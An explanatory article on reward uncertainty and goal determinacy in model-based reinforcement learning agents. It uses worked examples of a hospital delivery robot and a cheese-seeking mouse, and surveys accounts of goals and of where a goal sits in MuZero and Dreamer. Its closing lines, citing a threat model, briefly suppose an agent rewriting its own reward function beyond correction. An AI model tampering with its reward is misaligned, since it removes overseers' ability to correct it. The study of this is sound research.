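# Reward uncertainty and the determinacy of goals in model-based reinforcement learning agents

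## Background: rewards, world models and planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions and uses these predictions to plan.

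A model-based reinforcement learning agent may not have a goal, and if it does, the goal may not be what the reward measures. Training shapes the agent through the rewards it received in the situations it met, which may not determine what, if anything, it pursues in other situations. Some researchers also design agents that have a probability distribution over several reward functions instead of a single reward function, partly in the hope that an agent unsure of its reward will leave decisions to the people it works for. Whether an agent's goal is determinate is a separate problem from what changes when the agent is unsure of its reward, but both problems use the same few mathematical tools.

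### Markov decision processes

The standard description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on how much data learning requires, lists its five parts:

- states: the situations the agent can be in, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient;
- actions: what the agent can do, such as turn left or prescribe a drug;
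- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a): the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a): the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier.

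A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow: the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. Kevin Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 then adds 0.86 to the return if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, the return includes only the next reward.

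Two functions record how good things are in the long run. The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy after that. For the best possible policy, researchers write V⋆ and Q⋆, and these satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

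Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q⋆(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. V⋆(s) is the largest value of Q⋆(s, a) over the actions a.

Although Q⋆ appears on both sides of the equation, there is exactly one solution. Value iteration finds it by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the new guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The reward function, transition probabilities and discount factor therefore determine the value of every action, but they may not determine a unique optimal policy, because two actions can tie for the highest value.

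Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that one can always average such a reward into the simpler form R(s, a), but that the two versions are guaranteed to be equivalent only for one particular set of transition probabilities.

### Model-free and model-based agents

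A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly from experience. As the survey *World Models* (2026) describes it, the agent chooses an action by applying the learned function to the current state, without searching through hypothetical futures. A model-based agent estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from data, then plans as if the estimates were correct. This takes memory and computation, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* reports that in small, fully enumerable problems model-based methods need as little data as any method could, while many classical model-free methods need more. If the task changes, a model-based agent can often keep its estimated transition probabilities and plan again with a new reward function, without further experience.

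A typical model-based agent has four working parts. The world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The reward model predicts the reward. The value function estimates everything that lies beyond the point where the search stops, because no search can run for ever. The planner tries out courses of action inside the world model and keeps the one with the best score. For a search two steps deep, and with discounting added, the score in Murphy's overview comes to the expected value of

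R(s₀, a₀) + γ · R(s₁, a₁) + γ² · V̂(s₂)

where V̂ is the learned value estimate for the state in which the plan ends.

Real systems use their models at different times. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, searches a tree of possible moves each time it has to act. PlaNet also plans when it acts, using a model it has learned from images. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) explains that Dreamer uses its model earlier, to train a policy and a value function on imagined sequences of events. The policy then chooses actions directly, so when Dreamer acts it looks much like a model-free agent. The same paper notes that where such agents track uncertainty in their models, they do so mainly to stop the planner from exploiting the models' errors. This is uncertainty about how the world works, and standard designs do not include uncertainty about which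 reward to pursue.

The distinction between model-free and model-based agents is not always sharp. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, note that a model-free agent may implicitly build a model of its environment while learning its value function. There is some evidence for this. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) cites a report of map-like representations inside navigation agents that had not been given a map. Model-based agents differ in that their designers decided which component holds the model.

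### Planning two steps ahead

In one example, a hospital delivery robot has three states (dock, corridor and ward) and two actions (stay and go). It receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends charging at the dock and 5 for carrying its parcel from the corridor into the ward. The door out of the dock sticks one time in five.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | stay | 1 | dock |
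| Dock | go | 0 | corridor (probability 0.8) or dock (0.2) |
| Corridor | stay | 0 | corridor |
| Corridor | go | 5 | ward |
| Ward | either | 0 | ward |

Let γ be 0.9 and let the robot start at the dock with two steps to plan. The calculation runs backwards. With one step left only the immediate reward counts, so the dock is worth 1 (by staying), the corridor 5 (by going) and the ward 0. With two steps left, the choices at the dock are worth

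stay: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

go: 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) = 3.78

and the robot goes. Had it looked only one step ahead, it would have compared 1 with 0 and stayed.

The figure of 3.78 depends on the robot checking its state before it chooses again, so that it can charge instead if the door sticks. The expected value of committing in advance to "go, go" is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6. Committing to a sequence of actions in this way is called open-loop planning. It takes less computation, and the loss here is small, but the loss can be much larger. In an example that Murphy reproduces, the best open-loop plan earns 20, while an agent that checks its state after the first step can earn 30.

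If the task instead continues forever, a robot that never leaves the dock collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot that tries the door can expect 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10) = 5.4 at best. Staying is now correct, but a two-step search will reach this answer only if the value function gives the right values for rewards beyond the search: 10 for the dock, 5 for the corridor and 0 for the ward. With the same reward function and world model, the robot stays if it looks one step ahead, goes if it looks two steps ahead, and stays if it counts all future rewards. An observer who doesn't know how far ahead the robot looks could easily infer the wrong reward function from its behavior.

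### When the reward is unknown

So far, the robot has had its reward function from the start. Kang (2026) calls this the forward problem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. The inverse problem, known as inverse reinforcement learning, is to work out the reward function from someone's behaviour.

Suppose the robot does not know whether the ward wants deliveries. A delivery earns 5, as before, under one candidate reward function, R₁, but nothing under the other, R₂. The two functions are otherwise the same, and the robot gives each a probability of one half. It then watches a nurse steer an identical robot through a task that lasts exactly two steps. The nurse starts at the dock and chooses "go".

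To learn anything from this, the robot needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's choices depend on their rewards. It could assume that people always choose the best action, but then a single slip by the nurse would rule out the true reward function for good. A common and more forgiving assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better actions more often, with probability

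P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q⋆(s, a′))

where Q⋆ is the optimal Q-function under R and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the choice approaches the optimal one. (Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, although in physics and in much of machine learning a higher temperature means more randomness.)

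Kang derives a choice rule of the same form in two ways. In the first, which economists favour, a person always picks the best option, but each option's value includes a random shock the observer cannot see. In the second, the person gets a bonus for varying their choices. With the right settings, choice data cannot distinguish the two explanations. Kang's Q-function differs slightly from the earlier one. Its Bellman equation replaces the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over next actions with the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s′, a′)) over those actions, a smooth approximation that is never smaller than the maximum. Kang's rule and the earlier one can therefore give different probabilities for the same reward.

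Bayes' rule turns the nurse's choice into a new probability for each candidate. Multiply the old probability of a candidate by the probability it gave to what the nurse did, then divide by the total over all candidates:

P(R | s, a) = P(a | s, R) · P(R) / Σ P(a | s, R′) · P(R′)

Under R₁, "go" is worth 3.78 and the other action 1.9, as above, so with β = 1 the nurse would choose "go" with probability 0.87. Under R₂, "go" is worth only 0.18 against 1.9, and the probability falls to 0.15. The robot's probability for R₁ therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.15), or about 0.85. This result depends strongly on β. If the robot assumed that the nurse chose almost at random, with β = 0.1, the same observation would raise its probability for R₁ only to 0.54. With β = 3, the probability would rise above 0.99.

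A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state, rather than the state itself. For instance, a camera image of a door may fit several places in a building. The agent can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The best policy then depends on the history only through this belief.

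An unknown reward can also be modelled as a POMDP. The robot can see where it is, and the hidden part of the state is which of R₁ and R₂ is correct. Murphy formulates such problems for agents that learn about the reward function by receiving rewards. The robot in the example learns from a person's behaviour instead, so it also needs a behavioural model. Solving a POMDP exactly is feasible only for small problems, so practical agents use approximations.

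Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, fits a reward model to people's judgements about which outputs are better. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to score highly on that reward model, usually treating it as a single fixed reward function.

### Three questions about an "uncertain goal"

The planning robot has a definite goal because its program contains a table of rewards and a planner that maximises them. A trained neural network may contain no such table, and possibly nothing about it, including its inner workings, settles which of several goals it has. Its goal would then be indeterminate. How often this happens depends on what a goal is, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that.

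The robot would make the same two-step choice at the dock for any delivery reward above about 2.4, so an observer could not infer from that choice that the reward is 5. The reward function is unidentified on that evidence, even though it is written in the code. Skalse and Abate regard some ambiguity of this kind as inherent in inferring rewards from behaviour, since people and machines can do the same thing for different reasons.

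Reward uncertainty is the agent's own uncertainty about which reward it should serve, as when the robot assigns a probability of 0.85 to R₁. Everitt and Hutter use separate symbols for the utility function an agent maximises, its beliefs about the environment and its designer's true utility function. This separation is useful because an agent can be certain of its reward but wrong about what its designer wanted, and it can also be uncertain about its reward even though its design is definite. With a probability of 0.85 on R₁, a delivery is worth 4.25 on average, which is still above 2.4. On a two-step task, the uncertain robot therefore leaves the dock, just as a certain one would, and an observer in the corridor could not tell them apart.

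## What it means for an agent to have a determinate goal

The delivery robot's goal was easy to state because its designers had written it down as a table of rewards, but a mouse has no such table. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end and reaches the cheese every time. Most people would say it wants the cheese. Philosophers and computer scientists have at least four accounts of what would make this true, based on the mouse's preferences, the best interpretation of what it does, how it would behave if the world worked differently, or something inside its head. The accounts mostly agree about this mouse but disagree about odder cases, such as a mouse that always turns right in a corridor where the cheese always happens to be on the right.

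### Utility read off from preferences

Economists usually start from preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when an agent's preferences amount to maximising a single quantity. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. It rests on four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate for sequences of experience:

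- completeness: of any two lotteries, the mouse prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C;
- independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged;
- continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

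The mouse's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the mouse always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose a whole piece of cheese has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0. If the mouse is indifferent between a crumb for certain and a 30% chance of a whole piece, the crumb must have utility 0.3. Multiplying all three utilities by the same positive number or adding the same number to each leaves the mouse's preferences unchanged, but any other change to the utilities would alter some of them. A mouse that satisfies the axioms therefore has a determinate goal.

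The theorem starts from a complete ranking of lotteries, but with a mouse we observe only movements. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, studied what follows from behaviour alone. In their framework, an observer explains a system by attributing to it both a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. They proved that for any deterministic behaviour, some such attribution makes that behaviour uniquely optimal. The observer can attribute to the system the belief that a single departure from its behaviour would permanently ruin its chance of success. Under such an attribution, a mouse that walks in circles has the goal of walking in exactly those circles, and a stone has the goal of lying still. More observation would not rule out these attributions, because the observer in this framework already knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence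 of inputs.

The trivial-utility objection starts from the theorem that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If so, calling an agent a utility maximiser gives no information about it. The usual reply is to limit which utility functions count. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to do this, which are to stop utility from depending on the system's own actions or to penalise complicated utility functions. If utility can depend only on who ends up with the cheese, for example, a mouse that runs in circles no longer looks like an expert at pursuing its goal. But the theorem doesn't supply these limits, so they have to come from somewhere else. A blanket ban on goals about one's own actions would also be odd, since dancers have such goals.

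### Which goals can be written as rewards

Reinforcement learning builds on a stronger assumption, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected total reward. To establish exactly when this is true, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference relation over histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries on histories.

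With the four axioms in place, a reward function of a kind already exists: at each step, pay the agent the change in the utility of its history so far. The trouble is that this payment may depend on everything that has ever happened. The rewards in a Markov decision process depend only on the latest step, and for those the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in value between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which can depend on t but not on A or B. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if utility has the form

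u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t · h is the history h with step t in front and r(t) is the reward for that step. This is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. The reward function is unique up to a positive scale factor. Adding a constant to every reward is no longer harmless, because histories differ in length and a mouse that earns a bonus per step has a reason to dawdle.

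Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. Suppose the goal is for the mouse to turn left on one visit and right on the next, or the reverse. Whether a right turn is good then depends on the previous turn, so a reward based only on the latest step can't express the goal. This is easily fixed by including the previous turn in the state.

Goals with a safety limit are harder to repair. Suppose a mouse wants as much cheese as possible, provided that its chance of meeting the cat is at most 10%. It prefers one piece of cheese with no risk to three pieces with a 20% risk. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the mouse gets its chosen option or stays safely at home with nothing. The riskier option then gives 1.5 pieces on average with a 10% risk, which is within the limit, so the mouse prefers it to an average of half a piece with no risk. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues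 use a more abstract example of the same kind to show that maximising one reward under a constraint on another can fall outside the hypothesis.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) treat these conditions as a reason for caution, because writing a goal as a reward forces it to obey the five axioms and they doubt that every goal should. Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two things or be indifferent between them, but some philosophers think that happiness and justice, for instance, cannot be ranked against each other. Independence excludes some forms of caution about risk that people show in experiments. Abel and colleagues add that preferences are only one way to describe goals. They ask only that researchers notice what they give up when they write down a reward, and do not reject the hypothesis itself.

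Incomplete preferences can make an agent's goal indeterminate. If nothing about the mouse determines how it ranks cheese against safety, several utility functions can fit every ranking it does have, and none of them is uniquely correct. Its behaviour may still look sensible. A designer can avoid this incompleteness by writing down a single reward function, but that function determines only what the designer asked for.

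### Goals as the best interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict it. He called this way of explaining a system the intentional stance. On this account, the mouse wants cheese because attributing that goal to it helps predict where it will go when someone moves the cheese. The account also answers the trivial-utility objection, since saying that the circling mouse "wants to walk in those circles" predicts nothing that a plain description of the circles would not. Turning this answer into a definition is harder, and McGregor and colleagues concede that their formal version cannot distinguish attributions that help prediction from those that do not.

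In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked what would determine the correct interpretation of a person if the interpreter started with no knowledge of the person's beliefs, desires or language. Davidson called this task radical interpretation. He allowed his interpreter only facts about behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Both added principles that any acceptable interpretation must respect, such as that the person is broadly rational and believes roughly what the evidence supports. Both also hoped to rely heavily on theorems from decision theory that derive an agent's beliefs and desires together from its preferences.

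Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that no existing theorem can do it. The one Davidson and Lewis relied on belongs to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent ranks pieces of news by how welcome they would be. Expected utility multiplies probability by utility, and in Jeffrey's theory preferences fix only the products. Here are two interpretations of one mouse, which is about to find cheese, meet the cat or do neither:

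| News | Probability (first reading) | Utility (first reading) | Probability (second reading) | Utility (second reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The product of probability and utility in each row is the same under both readings (allowing for rounding), and the mouse ranks every piece of news identically, including combinations such as "cheese or neither". Yet under one reading the mouse thinks cheese and cat are equally likely and cares about them equally, while under the other it thinks cheese is more likely but fears the cat much more than it wants the cheese.

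Other theorems avoid this result by assuming more about the agent. Leonard Savage's version yields a single set of probabilities, but only for agents with preferences over impossible acts, such as an act with the same consequence whether or not a meteorite has wiped out humanity. No actual agent comes close to meeting his conditions. James Joyce's version adds facts about which propositions the agent finds more likely, and Richard Bradley's adds preferences between "if … then" statements. An interpreter with only physical facts could not discover either. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that each theorem fails to determine a single interpretation, applies to no actual agent, or needs information that the interpreter cannot have.

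Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the mouse's goal indeterminate or only unidentified. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what an agent believes and wants, so they attribute the failure to the method of interpretation. Lewis accepted some indeterminacy where the agent is muddled, as in "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". He thought that if any more remained, philosophers had not yet found all the constraints. Davidson was willing to say that there may be no fact of the matter, but he compared the remaining freedom to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The two readings of the mouse differ by more than a choice of scale, because the optimist and the pessimist could make different choices after an experimenter taught them the true odds of meeting the cat.

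The dispute has recently moved to AI. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to build "thought loggers", systems that would list an AI system's goals, beliefs and probabilities over time. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers does not require a system to have a mind in order to have goals in this sense, so even a thermostat has the goal that the room be at 70 degrees.

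A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises an old problem for this plan. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and goals may satisfy every constraint on interpreting an AI agent equally well. The log would then reflect the interpreter's choices as much as facts about the system. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints or give up the view that interpretation fixes what an agent thinks.

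Chalmers has a partial reply, because a thought logger would have the network's weights, internal activity and history as well as its behaviour. It could draw on what each internal state carries information about as well as what the state does. This evidence could separate the two readings of the mouse. If researchers found the internal state that encodes how likely the cat is, they would know the probability and could divide it out. But they would first have to establish that the state was a probability estimate and not, say, a measure of fear, and establishing this is part of what the interpretation was meant to do. Chalmers does not think anyone has a complete theory of this kind yet.

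### Goals as a readiness to adapt

A different test is to move the cheese. The mouse that always turns right behaves exactly like a cheese-seeking mouse as long as the cheese stays on the right, but if the cheese moves, only the cheese-seeking mouse will change course.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, the corridor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse switches to the left after learning this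 over repeated trials, then the location of the cheese was among its reasons for going right. The mouse should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues say, a policy trained by reinforcement learning is in general not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Developers often freeze a policy after training, and a frozen policy will usually carry on as before when its actions start to have different effects. They treat a thermostat the same way, because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that. By the same test, a model-based agent that keeps updating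 its world model and replanning should qualify as an agent without its training process, at least for changes that the model can learn.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine learning, functions and goals*, also bases agency on the learning process but attributes it to the trained system. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to later in the episode, whereas supervised learning only improves the response to each separate input. For this reason, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not.

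MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, object that the earlier definition gives only a yes or a no and depends on how the modeller has labelled the variables. Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes today, from "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where it goes in general. A modeller can describe the same mouse and cheese with or without mechanisms, but the procedure finds an agent only in the description that has them.

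Their alternative is a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It formalises Dennett's idea: a policy is directed at a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict it. The calculation takes a candidate utility function U and considers an agent at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. At each level it assumes the most random policy that achieves that much expected utility, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. For a single decision these are the Boltzmann-rational policies of the previous section, one for each value of β. For longer tasks they use the smoothed Bellman equation that Kang uses. The score is

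MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, π_β(d | s) is the probability that the model gives to the decision d the agent took in situation s, and n is the number of options it had. The expectation is over what the agent actually does. The score therefore measures how much better the goal predicts the agent than blind guessing would.

If the cheese is equally likely to appear on either side, a mouse that heads towards it 80% of the time scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always heads towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does one that always turns right. Multiplying the utility function by ten or adding a constant doesn't change the scores. Neither does reversing its sign, so a mouse that always flees the cheese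 also scores 0.69. Ignoring the sign makes sense for a measure of whether the mouse's success or failure is an accident, but whoever uses the measure has to check the sign of β to tell whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese.

MEG's utility function covers only variables that the researcher has chosen, so it avoids the trivial-utility objection when those variables exclude the agent's own actions. If the actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the top score. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a bad choice of variables can also make a goal-directed agent look aimless, as when a mouse pursues something the researcher didn't measure. They describe the score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides.

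A high goal-directedness score does not necessarily identify an agent's goal. One experiment used a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff, and compared optimal policies as the region grew from one square to four. Measured against the true reward, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier task provides less evidence of deliberate pursuit. When a neural network was used to find the utility function that best predicted each policy, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that counted only those squares predicted them better than the reward for which they were optimal. If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, these policies had the narrower goal. Anyone who thinks the reward was the goal must accept that the utility function that best predicts an agent's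 behaviour can differ from its goal.

MEG also covers only the situations that the agent meets. In a corridor where the cheese is always on the right, the mouse that always turns right gets the maximum score. Kenton and colleagues' test would show that this mouse isn't responding to where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under deliberate changes to the environment might combine the advantages of both approaches.

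### Goals as internal states

On a mechanistic account, the mouse wants cheese if it has an internal state that represents cheese and steers the mouse towards it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) surveys the main proposals: the state carries information about the thing, it affects behaviour, its structure mirrors that of the thing, or a process like evolution selected it for carrying that information.

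Researchers can test some of this in neural networks. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without telling it the rules. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to identify what was on each square, and it had an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered the activity so that a black piece read as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, which shows that it had a representation of the board and used it.

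A system can represent cheese without wanting it. A mouse that fears cheese, for example, also needs to know where the cheese is. Whether a state is a goal depends on what the rest of the system does with it. Here Chalmers relies on a principle from the interpretive tradition, that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Goals are also hard to probe for in practice, because training a probe requires examples labeled with the right answers. An Othello board supplies those labels, but nobody has an independent record of a network's goals. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models represent the world is strong, but leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough to count as goals.

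Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise two further objections in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. First, different systems, or different parts of one system, may realise the same goal in entirely different ways, so a probe that finds it in one place may miss it in another. Second, part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, if a mouse has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow, there may be nothing inside it that determines whether its goal is cheese or yellow things. Chalmers would either include the mouse's surroundings and history among the facts to interpret, or accept a goal described from the mouse's own point of view, such as "the yellow stuff around here".

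Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two artificial tasks, and used another classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly. The result is weak evidence about agents, because the small networks learned to sort points into two groups by supervised learning, and in Butlin's view such systems are not agents. Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals in raw weights, whereas the Othello researchers looked at activity. They cite a more interesting finding by El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found brain cells in mice that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. This suggests that an animal can reliably reach a goal without a separate representation of it.

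### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly from these problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement reflects how well the observer's model fits the system. Most of their argument consists of variations on the mouse-and-cheese example.

If the cheese is removed, a mouse searching for it looks the same as a mouse wandering about, and both get a MEG score of 0. The score is also 0 if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, since random movement is then as good as any other. These cases are a problem for anyone who reads a score of 0 as proof that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they say explicitly that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A causal account handles the missing cheese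 better, because it is based on what the mouse would do if the cheese came back.

With two mice the difficulty is computational. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the causal diagram then contains loops, so the standard way of calculating probabilities no longer works, and that game-theoretic methods need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. They are right that MEG as it stands does not cover such cases. The framework of Kenton and colleagues does allow several agents, and permits loops between the mice's decision rules while keeping each round of play free of them. In any case, a quantity can have a definite value even if computing it is impractical.

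The objection from granularity is more serious, and it affects all four accounts. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It is also unclear whether the mouse would still run if it could claim the cheese now but eat it only tomorrow. In a corridor with one ordinary piece of cheese, all these goals lead to the same behaviour and would tend to get similar MEG scores, and an internal state that responds to the cheese would fit any of them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids the question only by assuming that the mouse already has preferences over every possible outcome.

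Defenders can answer many such questions by experiment, for example by offering the mouse bread or replacing the cheese with a different piece. An observer must first choose which distinctions to test, but this doesn't make the answers subjective, just as a table's length isn't subjective because someone chose to measure it rather than the table's weight. But this reply works only if the mouse already has a disposition for the experiment to reveal. If nothing in its brain or its past settles how it would treat cheese that it could own but never eat, its goal is indeterminate on that point, and an experiment might teach it a new preference.

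## Where a goal could sit inside a model-based agent

It is easier to look for a goal in a model-based agent than in a mouse's brain, because designers chose the agent's parts. Four things could plausibly count as its goal: the reward function that trains it, the reward model that predicts this reward, the value function, and the criterion by which the planner ranks courses of action. All four would favour the same actions in a perfectly trained agent, but they can favour different actions in an imperfectly trained one. Anyone who thinks of goals as internal states then has to choose between them.

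### The four candidates

| Candidate | Input | How it comes about | Effect once the agent stops learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | whatever the designers connect to it, such as a scanner at the ward door | designers write it or people supply it | none |
| Reward model | a modelled state and an action | learns to predict the rewards received | scores the steps inside the search |
| Value function | a modelled state | learns from rewards and from its own estimates for later states | scores everything beyond the search |
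| Planner's criterion | an imagined course of action | designers write the formula | ranks the options |

Suppose the hospital cancels deliveries and sets their reward to 0. If the delivery robot has stopped learning, it keeps delivering. Suppose instead that it has updated its reward model but not its value function, which still assigns 5 to the corridor and 0 to the ward. If the robot is in the corridor and plans one step ahead, going to the ward scores 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, while staying scores 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The robot waits in the corridor indefinitely, although the old reward favoured going to the ward and the new one gives no reward for waiting. With the same estimates, a planner that chose the lowest-scoring action instead of the highest would send it to the ward.

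MuZero (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) has all four. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and rates the possible moves from it. The search scores each line of play using the predicted rewards along it and the value estimate at its end. In chess and Go there is no reward until the game is over, so the scores depend almost entirely on the value estimates. The move ratings also matter, because the search may never examine a move with a very low rating.

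DreamerV3 (Hafner and colleagues, 2023), a later version of Dreamer, also has a reward model and a value function (the critic), but it uses them only to train its policy (the actor) on imagined sequences about fifteen steps long. After training, an engineer could delete the reward model and the critic without changing any of the agent's actions. If DreamerV3 has a goal by then, the goal must lie in the actor and in the part of the world model that tracks the present state for the actor. The actor does not necessarily learn what the critic learns, and researchers have trained an agent in which the two learned different goals.

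Some designs give the reward model a larger role. In RLHF, it supplies the reward used to train the policy. AssistanceZero, an assistant that helps people build in Minecraft, uses a reward model to predict what its user wants.

### Is the value function the goal?

In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Steven Byrnes argues that a model-based agent's goals sit in its value function. The agent Byrnes has in mind is a more capable descendant of MuZero that keeps learning after deployment. It uses its world model to predict what a plan would lead to and its value function to judge whether that would be desirable. Byrnes therefore considers the general debate about goal-directedness moot for this agent, which is "obviously goal-directed by design". Its goals are whatever its value function currently rates highly, so they can change whenever the value function does.

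The value function takes the world model's learned concepts as input, but the reward function usually does not. Byrnes gives the example of football, which people can like only because they have a concept of it. A pattern they have never conceived of might be rewarding, but they cannot plan to bring it about until they come across it. People can also like the idea that the universe is infinite, even though no reward circuit in the brain could check whether it is.

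In a later essay, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives a case where the reward function and the value function conflict. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because their value function rates taking it as bad, although their brain's reward function would score it as good. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that the reward comes to agree with their value function. Reward can correct a value function only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has already rewritten its reward function.

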